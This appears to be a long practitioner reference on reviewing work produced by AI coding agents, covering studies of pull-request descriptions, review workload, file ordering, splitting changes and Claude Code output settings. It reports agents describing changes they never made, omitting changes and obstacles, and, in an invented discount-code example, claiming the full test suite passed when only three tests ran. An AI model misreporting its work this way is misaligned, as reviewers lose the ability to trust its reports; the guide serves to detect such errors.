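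One study scored pull request descriptions on three things: whether the description was long enough for the amount of code changed, whether the types of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. Compared with hand labels on 600 pull requests, the score missed 45% of the mismatches between description and code, and 26% of the pull requests it flagged had no mismatch. Correcting for both errors gives a mismatch rate of about 2.4%.

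The researchers also manually sorted 432 descriptions with a partial or serious mismatch. In 45% of them, the agent described changes it hadn't made. Another 22% left out significant changes, and 19% contained only placeholder or generic text.

Project maintainers accepted 28% of the pull requests whose descriptions seriously mismatched their changes, and 80% of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests and had only 3% of those accepted, so the gap is not clear evidence that reviewers catch the problem. Among the other four agents, maintainers accepted 62% of the mismatched pull requests and about 82% of the rest. Some of the mismatched pull requests may have contained good changes despite their descriptions.

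Agents' descriptions are no worse than people's by another measure. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) used CodeBERT, a language model trained on text and code, to score how closely descriptions matched their diffs in meaning, and agents averaged 0.94 and humans 0.93. However, scores like these mostly show that the description and the code are about the same subject, so a description of a new test might score just as well if the agent had never written the test.

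A mismatch rate of 2% and an unfaithful-claim rate of 37% can both be right because the studies looked for different things. Gong and colleagues compared broad features of a description with the code, while Yang and colleagues checked each claim, including claims about whether the software works. For example, an agent can list the right files but wrongly claim that the bug is fixed.

An accurate description can also be too long to be useful. Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, complains that agents typically summarise everything they changed. He calls the result "complete, but very long" and says it takes a lot of time just to understand what the pull request is about. He would rather have one sentence on what changed and why, followed by the points on which the author wants an opinion, such as a reversed default setting.

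This is one developer's view, and he offers no measurements. But it fits with the limit on how much reviewers can read, since a reversed default setting is easy to miss as the fourteenth item in a list of 20. The diff already shows which lines changed, so the reviewer needs the description mainly for what the diff can't show, such as the purpose of the change and the checks that nobody ran.

### Checking a report claim by claim

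Nobody has tested a full procedure for checking reports with real reviewers. The one below follows from the kinds of error in these studies.

1. List the claims. Split sentences that contain two, and mark each claim as an action ("I edited the file") or an outcome ("the bug is fixed"). Outcomes need more care because an agent can do real work and still be wrong about the result.
2. Ask for the evidence for each claim, in the form of a command and its output or a line in the diff. Don't accept a fresh explanation, because the agent's prose can sway a checker, which is one reason Anthropic withholds it from auto mode's classifier. For an outcome, the evidence has to come from a check that the agent ran after its last relevant edit.
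3. Rerun the decisive command, meaning the one whose failure would make you reject the work. Run it yourself on the finished version.
4. Look for what the report doesn't mention. Go through the original request and find the claim that answers each part of it. Then look in the log for errors and in the diff for files that no claim accounts for.

Another model can do much of the searching. Yang and colleagues' checker, FaithDetector, compares each claim in a report with the trace, looks for the kinds of error they had found in real reports, and returns a verdict with the evidence. On 419 reports it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same underlying model scored about 80% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The reports and the error types both came from the SWE-chat collection, so the checker may do worse elsewhere.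 The judge in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study was lenient, which is a good reason to open the evidence and not rely on the verdict.

Suppose the developer in the discount-code example restores the database and starts a new run with clearer instructions. The agent should reject expired codes from midnight in the customer's time zone, check the new rule against the old codes in `legacy_codes.csv`, and leave the database alone. It finishes with this invented report:

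> Checkout now rejects expired codes from midnight in the customer's time zone. The three discount tests are no longer skipped, and the full test suite passes. I did not change the database.

The log has five entries:

```
1  read  checkout/coupons.py
2  read  legacy_codes.csv                 file not found
3  edit  checkout/coupons.py              +5 -2
4  edit  tests/test_discounts.py          +9 -3
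5  run   pytest tests/test_discounts.py   3 passed
```

The report contains four claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Codes expire at midnight in the customer's time zone | One discount test uses a customer several hours behind the server, and it passed after the last edit | Supported |
| The three discount tests are no longer skipped | The diff removes three skip markers, and step 5 shows three tests passing | Supported |
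| The full test suite passes | Step 5 ran only the discount tests | False |
| The database is unchanged | The log contains no database command and no script that could run one | Supported |

The agent saw only three tests pass, but its report covered all 215. To check the report, the developer runs `pytest` without a file name, which runs every test. The result is 213 passes and 2 failures, both in the code that prints invoices.

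The developer finds the omission by comparing the report with the request, since checking the four claims would never have revealed it. The request had three parts, but the report only makes claims about the time zone and the database. It leaves out the old codes because, in step 2, the agent looked for the file, didn't find it and continued without saying so. The new rule may be fine for old codes too, but some of them might have no expiry date, and nobody has checked how the checkout handles those.

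## Reviewing the code a run produces

The diff shows every code change, including any the final report leaves out, so a reviewer who doubts the report can read the diff if there is time. The diff doesn't show what a script did to a database.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

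### Are changes getting longer?

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that each change merged by a person contained 106% more significant lines of code than a year earlier, and that each developer submitted 51% more changes a month. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now gives reviewers about three times as much code as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51 = 3.1). Agents account for more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes, but that share doesn't cover the growth in the length of each change.

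*What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports a smaller increase of 64% in the size of the median pull request, based on data from DX, a developer analytics company.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted coding agents at different times. They compared the change in output at firms that had adopted agents with the change over the same period at firms that hadn't yet, which removes any trend common to both. Adoption raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study in Pipeline Mag, reports that the size of pull requests did not change significantly. The paper's figures fit that, since 1.30 / 1.23 = 1.06, or about 6% more lines per pull request. Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November with data up to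 August 2026, and Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, quotes increases of 44% in lines and 35.7% in pull requests, which is again about 6% more lines per pull request.

The largest numbers come from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. According to Huxiu's *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, developers who adopted agents like Claude Code wrote 741% more lines but opened only 65% more pull requests. That is about five times as many lines per pull request. However, people on GitHub often add code to their own projects without opening a pull request, so the ratio may be a poor measure of what reviewers receive.

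| | What it compares | Lines of code | Number of changes | Length of each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | Meta with itself a year earlier | – | +51% per developer | +106% |
| Houck | DX's data over time | – | Up | +64% (median) |
| Chen and Stratton | Firms that adopted agents at different times | +30% | +23% | No significant change |
| Demirer and colleagues | Developers before and after adopting agents | +741% | +65% | – |

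The Harvard estimate is the best guide to how adopting agents affects pull requests at an ordinary firm, because the Meta and DX figures have no comparison group and many other things can change in a year. But it is an average over whole firms, including developers who hardly use agents. If agents wrote a fifth of the pull requests and the rest stayed the same length, a 6% increase in average length would mean that the agents' pull requests were 30% longer.

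Wang and colleagues found that agents write longer solutions than people do to the same problem. Teams can also choose whether to submit a long solution as one pull request or split it into several. Meta's changes may have grown because its developers submitted long solutions as single pull requests, although the figures don't confirm this.

### More code or worse drafts?

Review can slow down because there is more code to read, in which case the team needs to decide what people should read. It can also slow down because each draft needs more repair, and then the team needs better checks before a person sees the drafts.

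The Harvard study best supports the second explanation. Pipeline Mag reports that after firms adopted agents, average review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%. The share of pull requests in which a reviewer asked for changes rose from 13% to 25%.

A firm that used to open 100 pull requests would have had 13 sent back. With 23% more pull requests, it would have 16 sent back at the old rate and 31 at the new rate. Of the 18 additional pull requests sent back, about three are due to the extra volume and the other 15 to the higher rate.

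In Woodruff's figures from the November version, waiting time and review time rose by more similar percentages. Code waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, as would happen if reviewers had more to get through. Once started, reviews took 58.5% longer, which is harder to explain by the number of pull requests if they were no bigger.

The increase in corrections could come from worse drafts or from stricter review rules. One engineer told the researchers that, after AI-generated code caused outages, a new rule required a senior colleague to approve all such code. Rules like that would lead to more waiting and more requested changes even if the drafts were as good as before. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which is consistent with both explanations. Reviewers may be repairing worse drafts, or they may be sending back drafts that were never much worse. Jellyfish,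 the analytics company that supplied the data, said of an early version of the study that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. That may be true of merged code even if the drafts got worse.

Meta's data fit the volume explanation. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have had thousands of reviews pending. Adams and colleagues don't report how often reviewers ask for corrections across the company, so worse drafts could be part of the problem too. One agent, RACER, handles well-defined jobs such as removing unused code, which are among the easiest an agent can get. Adams and colleagues report that people still revised about 41% of its merged changes before they went in.

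### What long changes did to review before agents

Research on code review linked long changes to poor coverage well before agents wrote much code. Most review tools list changed files alphabetically, so researchers can study how reviewers treat the files at the bottom.

Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli (2022), in *First Come First Served*, examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. Files near the top of the list received more comments, even after the researchers allowed for the number of lines added and other differences. They then ran an experiment in which everyone reviewed the same code, but a faulty file came first for some people and last for others. For one kind of defect, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when the file came last. If 60% of reviewers would find the defect when the file came first, about 35% would find it when the file came last (odds of 1.5 become 0.54). Position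 made no difference for the other kind of defect.

The experiment is good evidence that order matters because only the position changed. It also suggests that some faults stand out wherever they are.

In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 projects. With each additional file, the odds that any one file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. If a file in a five-file change had a 30% chance of getting a comment, adding ten more files would multiply its odds by 0.913¹⁰, or about 0.40, and lower the chance to about 15%. The reviewer would then comment on about two files out of 15, compared with one or two out of five. People do put more effort into a longer change, but not nearly in proportion to its length.

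The link between a file's position and actual bugs is weaker. Of the files listed first, 56.7% were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. These high rates show that the measure is crude, since a file that changes often will eventually be involved in a bug fix however well it was reviewed. The list is also alphabetical, so position isn't random, and some of the difference could come from the kinds of files that have names late in the alphabet.

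Changes of about ten files had a lower rate of later bug fixes than smaller or larger ones. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may not give a reviewer enough context. Another possibility is that people make many tiny changes to patch code that was already troublesome. Either way, the result is a reason not to split a change into the smallest possible pieces.

Files that attracted more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Comments may still be useful, since reviewers presumably comment most on the code that worries them. But a long discussion on a pull request isn't evidence that anyone has read all the code.

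Rahman and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of length. The first is that attention declines over a long sequence of similar tasks. Baum and colleagues found that reviewers tend to start at the top of the list, so the decline affects the files lower down each time. The second is that working memory is limited. A reviewer who reaches the fifteenth file may no longer remember exactly what changed in the second, and some faults are visible only when the two are compared, such as when one file stores a gift card's balance in pence and the other reads it as pounds.

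### Duplicate code and mild reviewers

A large codebase already contains functions for most common tasks, such as formatting a price. An agent that doesn't find the existing function may write its own. A developer who later fixes a bug in one version can easily miss the other.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured this in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source project. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions which do similar things get similar lists even if their wording differs. Each pull request then got one score:

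redundancy = highest similarity between any function the pull request adds and any function already in the project

Agents' pull requests averaged 0.29 and people's 0.15. These are similarity scores, so they don't mean that 29% of the agents' code was duplicated.

Because the score takes the highest value, it tends to rise with the number of functions added. If each new function had a 5% chance of closely resembling an old one, a pull request with one new function would have a 5% chance of containing a near-copy, and one with six would have a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶). Agents may therefore score higher partly because they add more functions. Maintainers have more near-copies to deal with either way, but the score doesn't show that an agent is more likely to duplicate code each time it writes a function.

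Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion-detection program on reviewers' comments on 3,858 pull requests from a wider set of popular Python projects. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on people's work, which more often showed disgust, anger, fear or surprise. The researchers conclude that agents' code looks plausible, so reviewers become less vigilant and miss the duplication.

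That is possible, but the tone of a comment is poor evidence for it. The program was trained on general English and could easily misclassify technical discussion. More importantly, a reviewer can ask politely for a complete rewrite. People may be milder towards an agent because there is no colleague to be annoyed with, or because they care less about its work. Silent approvals leave no comment to analyse. The redundancy scores also came from one project while the comments came from many, so the study does not test whether reviewers of a particular duplicate noticed it.

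A better test would count how often reviewers asked for a duplicate to be removed. In the Harvard data, reviewers at firms asked for changes nearly twice as often, so they don't seem to have become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* found that individual reviewers left fewer line comments as they gained experience. Both findings can be true if adopting agents makes reviewers stricter at first and the effect then fades.

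Whenever a change adds a general-purpose function, the reviewer should search the project for an existing version, because the diff doesn't show the code that the agent left untouched.

### Reading code that looks right

A reviewer usually knows something about a colleague's strengths and can ask why a line is there. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) points out that reviewers lack this help with an agent's code. A routine login check and a risky database change look equally assured, so the reviewer has little basis for deciding where to slow down. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, worked with 17 practitioners on a proposed design that would mark the risky parts of a change, and surveyed another 43 people. The study did not test whether such markings help reviewers catch more errors.

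Eye-tracking studies give some idea of where people look without such help. According to Rahman and colleagues, one study found that developers looked mostly at function calls, then at control flow (the lines that decide what runs next) and at the lines that declare a function. Another found that the declarations got the most attention, and a third that people looked longer at long and unusual names. These studies weren't about generated code, and people can look at a line without noticing that it is wrong. Still, the studies suggest that a missing line is harder to notice than a wrong one, because the reader has nothing to look at.

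Shorter changes will help only so much, since participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most of the silent defects even in single functions.

Code comments add length and can mislead. Huang and colleagues' data give only limited support to developers' common complaint that agents explain every line. They counted multi-line strings, which in Python are mostly notes describing what a function does. Agents added 16.5 such lines per file and people 15.8, a difference that could be due to chance. People clearly removed more, 26.3 lines compared with 8.5 for agents. The count leaves out ordinary one-line comments, so agents may still write more of those. If agents tend to leave old notes in place, some will describe code that has since changed.

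A comment is especially risky when it states what the code is meant to do. In the first discount-code run, the agent compared the expiry date with the server's clock. If it had written "reject codes after midnight in the customer's time zone" above that line, a reviewer might well have agreed with the comment and not checked the code. It is safer to work out what the line does first and then check whether the comment matches. Comments that only repeat the code can be deleted, but those that give a reason the code can't show, such as a legal limit on how long a gift card lasts, are worth keeping.

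### Which changes need a person

In Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, 44.3% of 230 agent-written pull requests merged in May and June 2026 had no recorded human reviewer. The pull requests came from projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten GitHub stars. The developer who ran the agent may have read the code before opening the pull request, so it isn't clear how much of it went unread. In Kerner's account of the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written, while only 14% said they had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

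Meta deliberately skips human review for some code changes. Its RADAR system excludes sensitive code, estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause trouble, and then has a language model read it. Changes that pass every stage can be merged without human review. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000. Meta later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often.

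These results suggest that software can recognise many of the changes that need little human attention. They don't show that automated review is better than human review, because RADAR picks the safest changes to begin with. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk estimate flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one ((60/10) / (40/90)), but 40% of the changes that cause incidents would still go unflagged.

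Houck stresses another drawback of removing people from review. Colleagues learn how a system works by reviewing each other's changes, and they will need that knowledge to review the next risky change. In the Harvard data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code.

Most teams don't have a risk model like Meta's, but they can ask the three questions in *Agentic Code Review*: what happens if the change breaks, how long the code will be in use, and how many people need to understand it. A team can merge a throwaway script for one person after a quick test, but someone needs to carefully read code that will handle customers' money for years.

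### What to read first

There is little reason to review changed files in alphabetical order. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 1,355 developers, only 10.2% thought it was the best order, and 63.9% worried that it could make them miss bugs. Many reviewers already use a different order, often starting with the largest edits, the files mentioned in the description, or the tests. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) looked for signs that reviewers followed two other orders, largest change first and most similar files first. In one industrial project, sorting by size moved the files needing most attention nearer the top, but it can also put a short, important change near the bottom, such as a single line that deletes a database column.

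No experiment has established the best order for a large agent-written change. Since files read late get less attention, it makes sense to start with the code where a missed error would do the most harm:

1. Read the request, then the list of changed files. Ask about any file that the request doesn't explain before reading further.
2. Read anything that touches stored data, money, passwords or access rights, however short it is.
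3. Read the main logic next, following it from one function to the next, whatever order the tool lists the files in. This puts related edits close together while you still remember them.
4. Write down the cases that could go wrong, then open the tests and look for those cases. If you read the tests first, you may only think of the cases that the agent thought of. Look also for tests that the agent removed, skipped or made easier to pass.
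5. Read the code that uses the new logic, such as the pages a customer sees.
6. Leave renamed functions, reformatted lines and generated files until last, and check them with a tool where you can.

If you stop partway, it helps to note where, because starting again at the top the next day would mean rereading the first files and might leave the last ones unread.

### When to send a change back

A workable rule is to send a change back if you can't read it carefully in one sitting and it contains parts that the team could merge separately. An hour is a reasonable limit for a sitting, though that number is a judgement. A part is separate if the product would still work with only that part merged.

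Suppose an agent adds gift cards to the online shop. The pull request changes 1,200 lines in 27 files.

| Part | Files | Lines | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database table for card balances | 1 | 40 | Read every line |
| Rules for issuing, spending and refunding | 3 | 180 | Read every line |
| Tests of those rules | 2 | 160 | Compare with your own list of cases |
| Checkout pages | 4 | 200 | Read, then try them |
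| Tests of the checkout pages | 2 | 180 | Compare with your own list of cases |
| An old function renamed throughout the project | 14 | 300 | Repeat the rename with a tool and compare |
| Generated list of installed packages | 1 | 140 | Check which packages are new |

Assume that the reviewer can read 400 lines an hour with care. Reading everything would take three hours, and in alphabetical order the 40 lines that change the database could easily come after the 14 files with the rename. The change fails the rule, so the reviewer sends it back and asks for three pull requests:

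- The rename goes first, because the other parts build on it. It has 300 lines but takes only a few minutes to check with a tool.
- The database table, the rules and their tests come next. They make 380 lines in six files and take 57 minutes.
- The checkout pages, their tests and the package list come last. The pages and tests make another 380 lines and take another 57 minutes, plus a few for the packages.

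The reviewer now has just under two hours of careful reading, split into two sittings, and starts the first with the database change. The database table could have been its own pull request, but its 40 lines of design would be hard to judge without the rules that use it.

Splitting takes the author little time, since the agent can do most of it. The agent might also alter the code as it splits it, so the author can compare the project after the third pull request with the original version of the change. The only differences should be corrections that a reviewer asked for.

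Some changes are hard to split. If all 1,200 lines had been a new pricing method that only works as a whole, the reviewer would have to plan three sittings or share the reading with a colleague. When two people share it, one of them should also read the code that connects the two halves.

### Reading again after a correction

An approval applies only to the version the reviewer read. When the agent corrects one fault, it can introduce another or edit something nobody asked it to touch. If one correction in ten contained a new fault, three corrections would have a 27% chance of adding at least one (1 − 0.9³). Reviewers now ask for changes nearly twice as often as before, so rereading corrected code has become a larger part of their job.

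In the gift card example, the reviewer finds that when a customer returns an order paid partly by gift card, the shop refunds the whole amount to their bank card. The agent's correction changes 45 lines. The reviewer should read the difference between the old and new versions rather than the agent's description of the fix, and then read the code that calls the changed functions, which is another 60 lines. Reading these 105 lines would take about 16 minutes. It would take 57 minutes to reread the whole second pull request and three hours to reread the original 1,200 lines.

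The tests need to run again too, including those for parts that the correction wasn't supposed to affect. If the agent has rewritten most of a file, the reviewer should treat the file as new. After two failed attempts to fix the same fault, it is usually better to discard that part and have the agent write it again from clearer instructions, because each patch adds code that somebody has to read.

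## Setting how much the agent prints

A developer can reduce the narration and the list of events around an agent's code, though no setting can shorten the code a reviewer has to read. The developer can tell the agent to write less, or have the interface hide some of the text until somebody asks for it, which leaves the record intact. Anthropic tried both in 2026, and some users complained each time.

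### "Read 3 files"

In February 2026, Claude Code stopped naming the files it read and printed a count instead, such as "Read 3 files". A search became "Searched for 1 pattern". Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, explained the change on Hacker News. The first version could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but by February runs often lasted minutes, hours or days. Users said the output was overwhelming in a terminal. Anthropic's staff had tried the shorter display for over a month. Cherny wrote that most users preferred it, but he gave no figures.

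Many of the people who objected wanted the file names and little else. A user called steinnes had often seen from the names that Claude lacked context, and had interrupted to supply it. Another user, btown, a chief technology officer, said that in a large codebase, files containing the word "payment" can belong to different parts of the business. About once a day, he saw an agent look in the wrong ones. He wanted to see the names in the first three seconds so that he could move on to another session once he knew Claude was looking in the right place.

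A screen-reader user had a more serious problem. Sighted people can skip text they don't need, but a screen reader speaks every line in order. This user had to choose between a count that didn't show which files Claude had read and a detailed view that took far too long to listen to.

These anecdotes come from people who cared enough to post, and they don't establish how many wrong turns anyone caught. But file names are quick to read. At five words each, a list of the 113 tool calls in a very long run would be 565 words, which takes a little over two minutes to read. Btown's check also comes at the start of a run, where Zhou and colleagues found that catching an error saved the most time. A count is shorter still, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether the agent had opened the coupon rules or three unrelated files.

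Anthropic compromised by changing what "verbose mode" showed. The mode now listed file paths and search patterns, and pressing Ctrl+O showed further detail, such as subagent output. Several people rejected this at first because they remembered the old verbose mode, which printed much more. One had scripts that depended on the old output. Cherny agreed that Anthropic should probably have renamed the mode.

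A setting like this helps only the people who find it. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March, it added notices and a selector to make the setting clearer, but most users still kept the default, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Most reviewers will probably never see what the default display leaves out.

### A 25-word limit

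The lower reasoning effort was one of three changes that Anthropic blamed for complaints in March and April that Claude Code had got worse. The second was a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The third was an instruction to write less, which Anthropic added on April 16 together with Claude Opus 4.7, a model it describes as "quite verbose".

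The instruction to Claude was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses "to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail". Under those limits, even a run with 113 tool calls would contain only about 2,900 words of narration, which would take 12 minutes to read.

Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no loss of quality. After users complained, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the system prompt at a time to see what each line did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

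The instruction was in use for only four days, so it can't explain complaints that began in early March. The drop is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say which evaluation it came from or how much scores normally vary. With enough evaluations, one will dip by chance, although a dip in two models is less likely to be chance.

Limiting an agent's narration to help the reader could plausibly harm the agent's work. A language model reads its own earlier text as it goes, so a paragraph between two tool calls may also serve as working notes. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.7's verbosity makes it smarter on hard problems.

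A small loss of quality could still be worth accepting if reviewers caught more errors. Suppose 20 runs in 100 contain an error and the reviewer catches 16% of them, as in the model at the start of this reference. About 17 errors get through (20 × 0.84). If writing less adds three faulty runs, the reviewer has to catch 27% of the errors to break even (23 × 0.73 = 16.8). The share of the output they read would then have to rise from 30% to 50% (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27), which means cutting the output by 40%. A limit on narration could do that in a run that is mostly narration, but not in one that is mostly code and test logs, which the limit doesn't shorten.

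Anthropic measured only the agent's side of this trade. Nobody has reported whether people caught more errors during those four days.

### Complaints about Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24. Within a week, users were complaining that it buried answers in explanation, according to *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026). On August 20, The Daily Claude (2026), an independent newsletter, counted three Reddit threads in 24 hours from people who found its output so padded that they skipped it. One developer with ten years' experience could barely follow the sentences, and another had stopped working on side projects.

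All of this is anecdotal, and satisfied users have little reason to start a thread. But Anthropic confirms that the model writes more. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* states that the model's replies are longer than those of earlier Opus models, that it readily announces what it is about to do, and that the documents it writes are often longer too. Anthropic also found the model's replies "lengthier and more detailed than is desirable" in safety tests that used long conversations.

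Some users also complain that output is too terse. In May, The Closing Window's *Opus 4.7 is Terse* (2026) described the model as hard to follow on complex work, and its writer fixed this with custom instructions to spell out the reasoning. Anthropic had called the same model verbose a month earlier. The disagreement may come from different tasks, or from people wanting different amounts of explanation.

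*Using Opus 5 Without Going Insane* (Svihla, 2026) shows some of the model's long answers beside the short ones Svihla got by replying "simplify". In one example, he asked why some tests ran only on Unix. The first answer was about 130 words long, and the simplified one was 28 words and much easier to understand.

Svihla's own examples suggest that shortening an answer can remove useful content, although he thinks the shorter answer almost always has the same content. The 130-word answer gave the file and line where the code states that the program runs only on Unix, which a reviewer would need to check the claim, and the 28-word answer left that out. In a second example, about where a program finds a login token, the long answer proposed trying three places and the short one only two.

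The short answer to that second question was also wrong. Svihla reports that after further rounds he was at least sure it was wrong, so brevity had helped him recognise a bad answer. But it had also removed some of the evidence he could have used to find out why it was bad.

### What Concise cuts and what it keeps

Anthropic (2026) added a built-in output style called Concise to Claude Code in the week of August 17. An output style is a set of writing instructions that Claude Code sends with every request.

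With Concise on, the first sentence of a reply gives the result or the answer. Claude drops the introduction, the running commentary and the summary at the end, and a simple question gets no more than three sentences. Four kinds of text keep their complete content, according to Anthropic's *Output styles*:

- error reports
- failing test output
- security warnings
- requests to confirm a destructive action

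Claude also answers in full when the user asks for an explanation or more detail.

These exceptions are sensible, but they don't cover skipped tests, assumptions or work the agent left undone. In the first discount-code run, no test failed, so an agent could follow Concise exactly and never mention the three skipped tests that mattered. Agents already leave obstacles out of their reports without being told to write less.

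Nothing enforces the exceptions either, because a style is only an instruction. The style also doesn't apply to most subagents, which have their own instructions. Nearly half of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected used at least one subagent.

Anthropic states that Claude works as thoroughly in Concise as in the default style. That may well be true, but the company also expected no harm from the April instruction. Vonk (2026) points out in *Claude Code ships a concise output style, and I already had one* that Anthropic has published neither the instruction's text nor a measurement of how much it shortens replies. He also notes that narration gives people a chance to step in. If an agent announces that it is about to change four files, the user can stop it first.

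Most of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never looked at the agent's reasoning during a run, so an announcement printed then wouldn't help them. Developers who do watch get most of the benefit from a one-sentence announcement before the first edit.

### Whether Opus 5.5 writes less

Claude Opus 5.5 followed on September 22. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* that it communicates better, and that Anthropic acknowledged communication had been a concern for users of Opus 5. Better communication could mean shorter replies or just clearer ones.

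*AI Tells* (2026), by the marketing firm Graphite, compares how often models and people use different words. Opus 5.5's word choice was closer to human writing than Opus 5's, which gives slight outside support to the claim about clarity. The comparison doesn't measure length, and a reply can sound natural and still be far too long. A team that switched to Opus 5.5 because of the complaints would need to compare the length of its own reports before and after to see whether they got shorter.

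### Controls in other tools

OpenAI's advice relies more on explicit limits. Its *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* suggests that the agent answer a simple yes-or-no question in at most two sentences. For work across several files, it suggests a short overview followed by up to five bullets, labelled "What changed", "Where", "Risks", "Next steps" and "Open questions".

The labels are useful because they give the agent a place to put bad news, and a reader can see at once if "Risks" is missing. Reviewers will want to add a label for the checks the agent ran, which the format lacks. The cap of five bullets is more doubtful. If a change carries four separate risks, the agent has to squeeze them into one bullet or drop some. It would be safer to limit how much the agent writes about each risk than to limit how many risks it can list.

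OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* describes this later model's default style as already "efficient, direct, and task-oriented". OpenAI also recommends that the model acknowledge the request and state its first step in one or two sentences before its first tool call. Willison noticed the Codex app doing this in April and thought it made long tasks feel less as if the model had crashed. This message could also reveal a misunderstanding if it states how the agent interprets the request, not only that it has started. Both guides predate GPT-6.2, so their advice may need adjusting for current models.

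Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that has since become Grok Build, takes up more of the screen than a terminal does. One commenter in the February discussion found that it was slow and used a lot of memory but was better at showing what the agent was doing. That is one opinion, but a window with panels has room to show file names without pushing everything else off the screen.

Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* announces that the Claude chat app's built-in Concise style is going away, while styles that users wrote themselves will carry over as skills, which are reusable sets of instructions. A team that keeps its preferred instructions in its own file is less affected by changes like this.

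Another approach, which Anthropic suggests for people who build their own agents on Claude Fable 5, is to give the agent a separate tool for messages the user must read. The agent can then narrate as much as it needs to, and the interface can hide the narration without hiding a warning.

### Writing less or showing less

The two kinds of control are easy to confuse because they make the screen look much the same.

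| | The agent writes less | The interface shows less |
|---|---|---|
| Narration in the trace | Shorter, and the missing text never existed | Complete |
| Commands and results in the trace | Complete | Complete |
| Effect on the agent's work | Possible, as in April | None, because the agent writes the same text |
| Cost of the run | Usually lower | Unchanged |
| Main danger | The agent leaves out something that only it could report | The reader never opens what is hidden |

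Hiding commands and their results is a safer default than leaving them out, since a reviewer who becomes suspicious can still open them. Writing less is reasonable for lead-ins and recaps, which nobody needs later. Assumptions are harder to handle. If the agent assumes that "expired" refers to the server's clock and doesn't write this down, the only trace is one comparison in the code. The reviewer can ask about it afterwards, but the reply will be a new explanation rather than a record of what happened.

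Hidden text also has to be easy to reach. After the February change, one user complained that Ctrl+O showed only the last four messages and that he needed a second shortcut to see the rest. Cherny replied that many terminals are too slow to draw a long history at once, and promised to show more. The displays that link each claim to its evidence make hidden text easier to reach, because the reader doesn't have to scroll.

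Reasoning text is an exception to the table. Some users in the February discussion wanted it back because they had caught Claude planning to look into something and then not doing it. But Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex encrypt the reasoning in their logs, so reviewers can't read it there. Asking for it in the reply may not work either. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 might decline to write out its reasoning word for word, and advises asking instead for a short explanation or a summary of its actions.

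Every permission prompt should prevent users from approving a command until they can read all of it. Claude Code's list of recently blocked actions has done this since October 30, even when the terminal window is simply too short to show the whole call, according to Anthropic's changelog (2026).

### Settings by situation

The following choices are judgements, since no study has compared them.

| Situation | What the agent should write | What the screen should show |
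|---|---|---|
| A small change that is easy to undo | The result and the checks it ran | Counts are enough, because the diff shows the change |
| The start of a longer run | One sentence on how it understands the request | File names and search terms |
| A long run that nobody is watching | Updates only when the plan changes, then a complete report | Collapsed events, with the full record saved |
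| Work on live data or a deployment | What each command will affect | Whole commands and the scripts they run |
| Unfamiliar code that the developer wants to learn | Reasons for its choices, as in Claude Code's Explanatory style | File names |
| A developer who uses a screen reader | Short text with the result first | File names in the text, without the full transcript |

Reasoning effort doesn't belong in this table because it controls how much the model thinks. Anthropic warns that lowering it on Opus 5 doesn't reliably shorten the reply, so a developer who lowers it to get less text may get worse work and just as much to read.

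### A sample instruction

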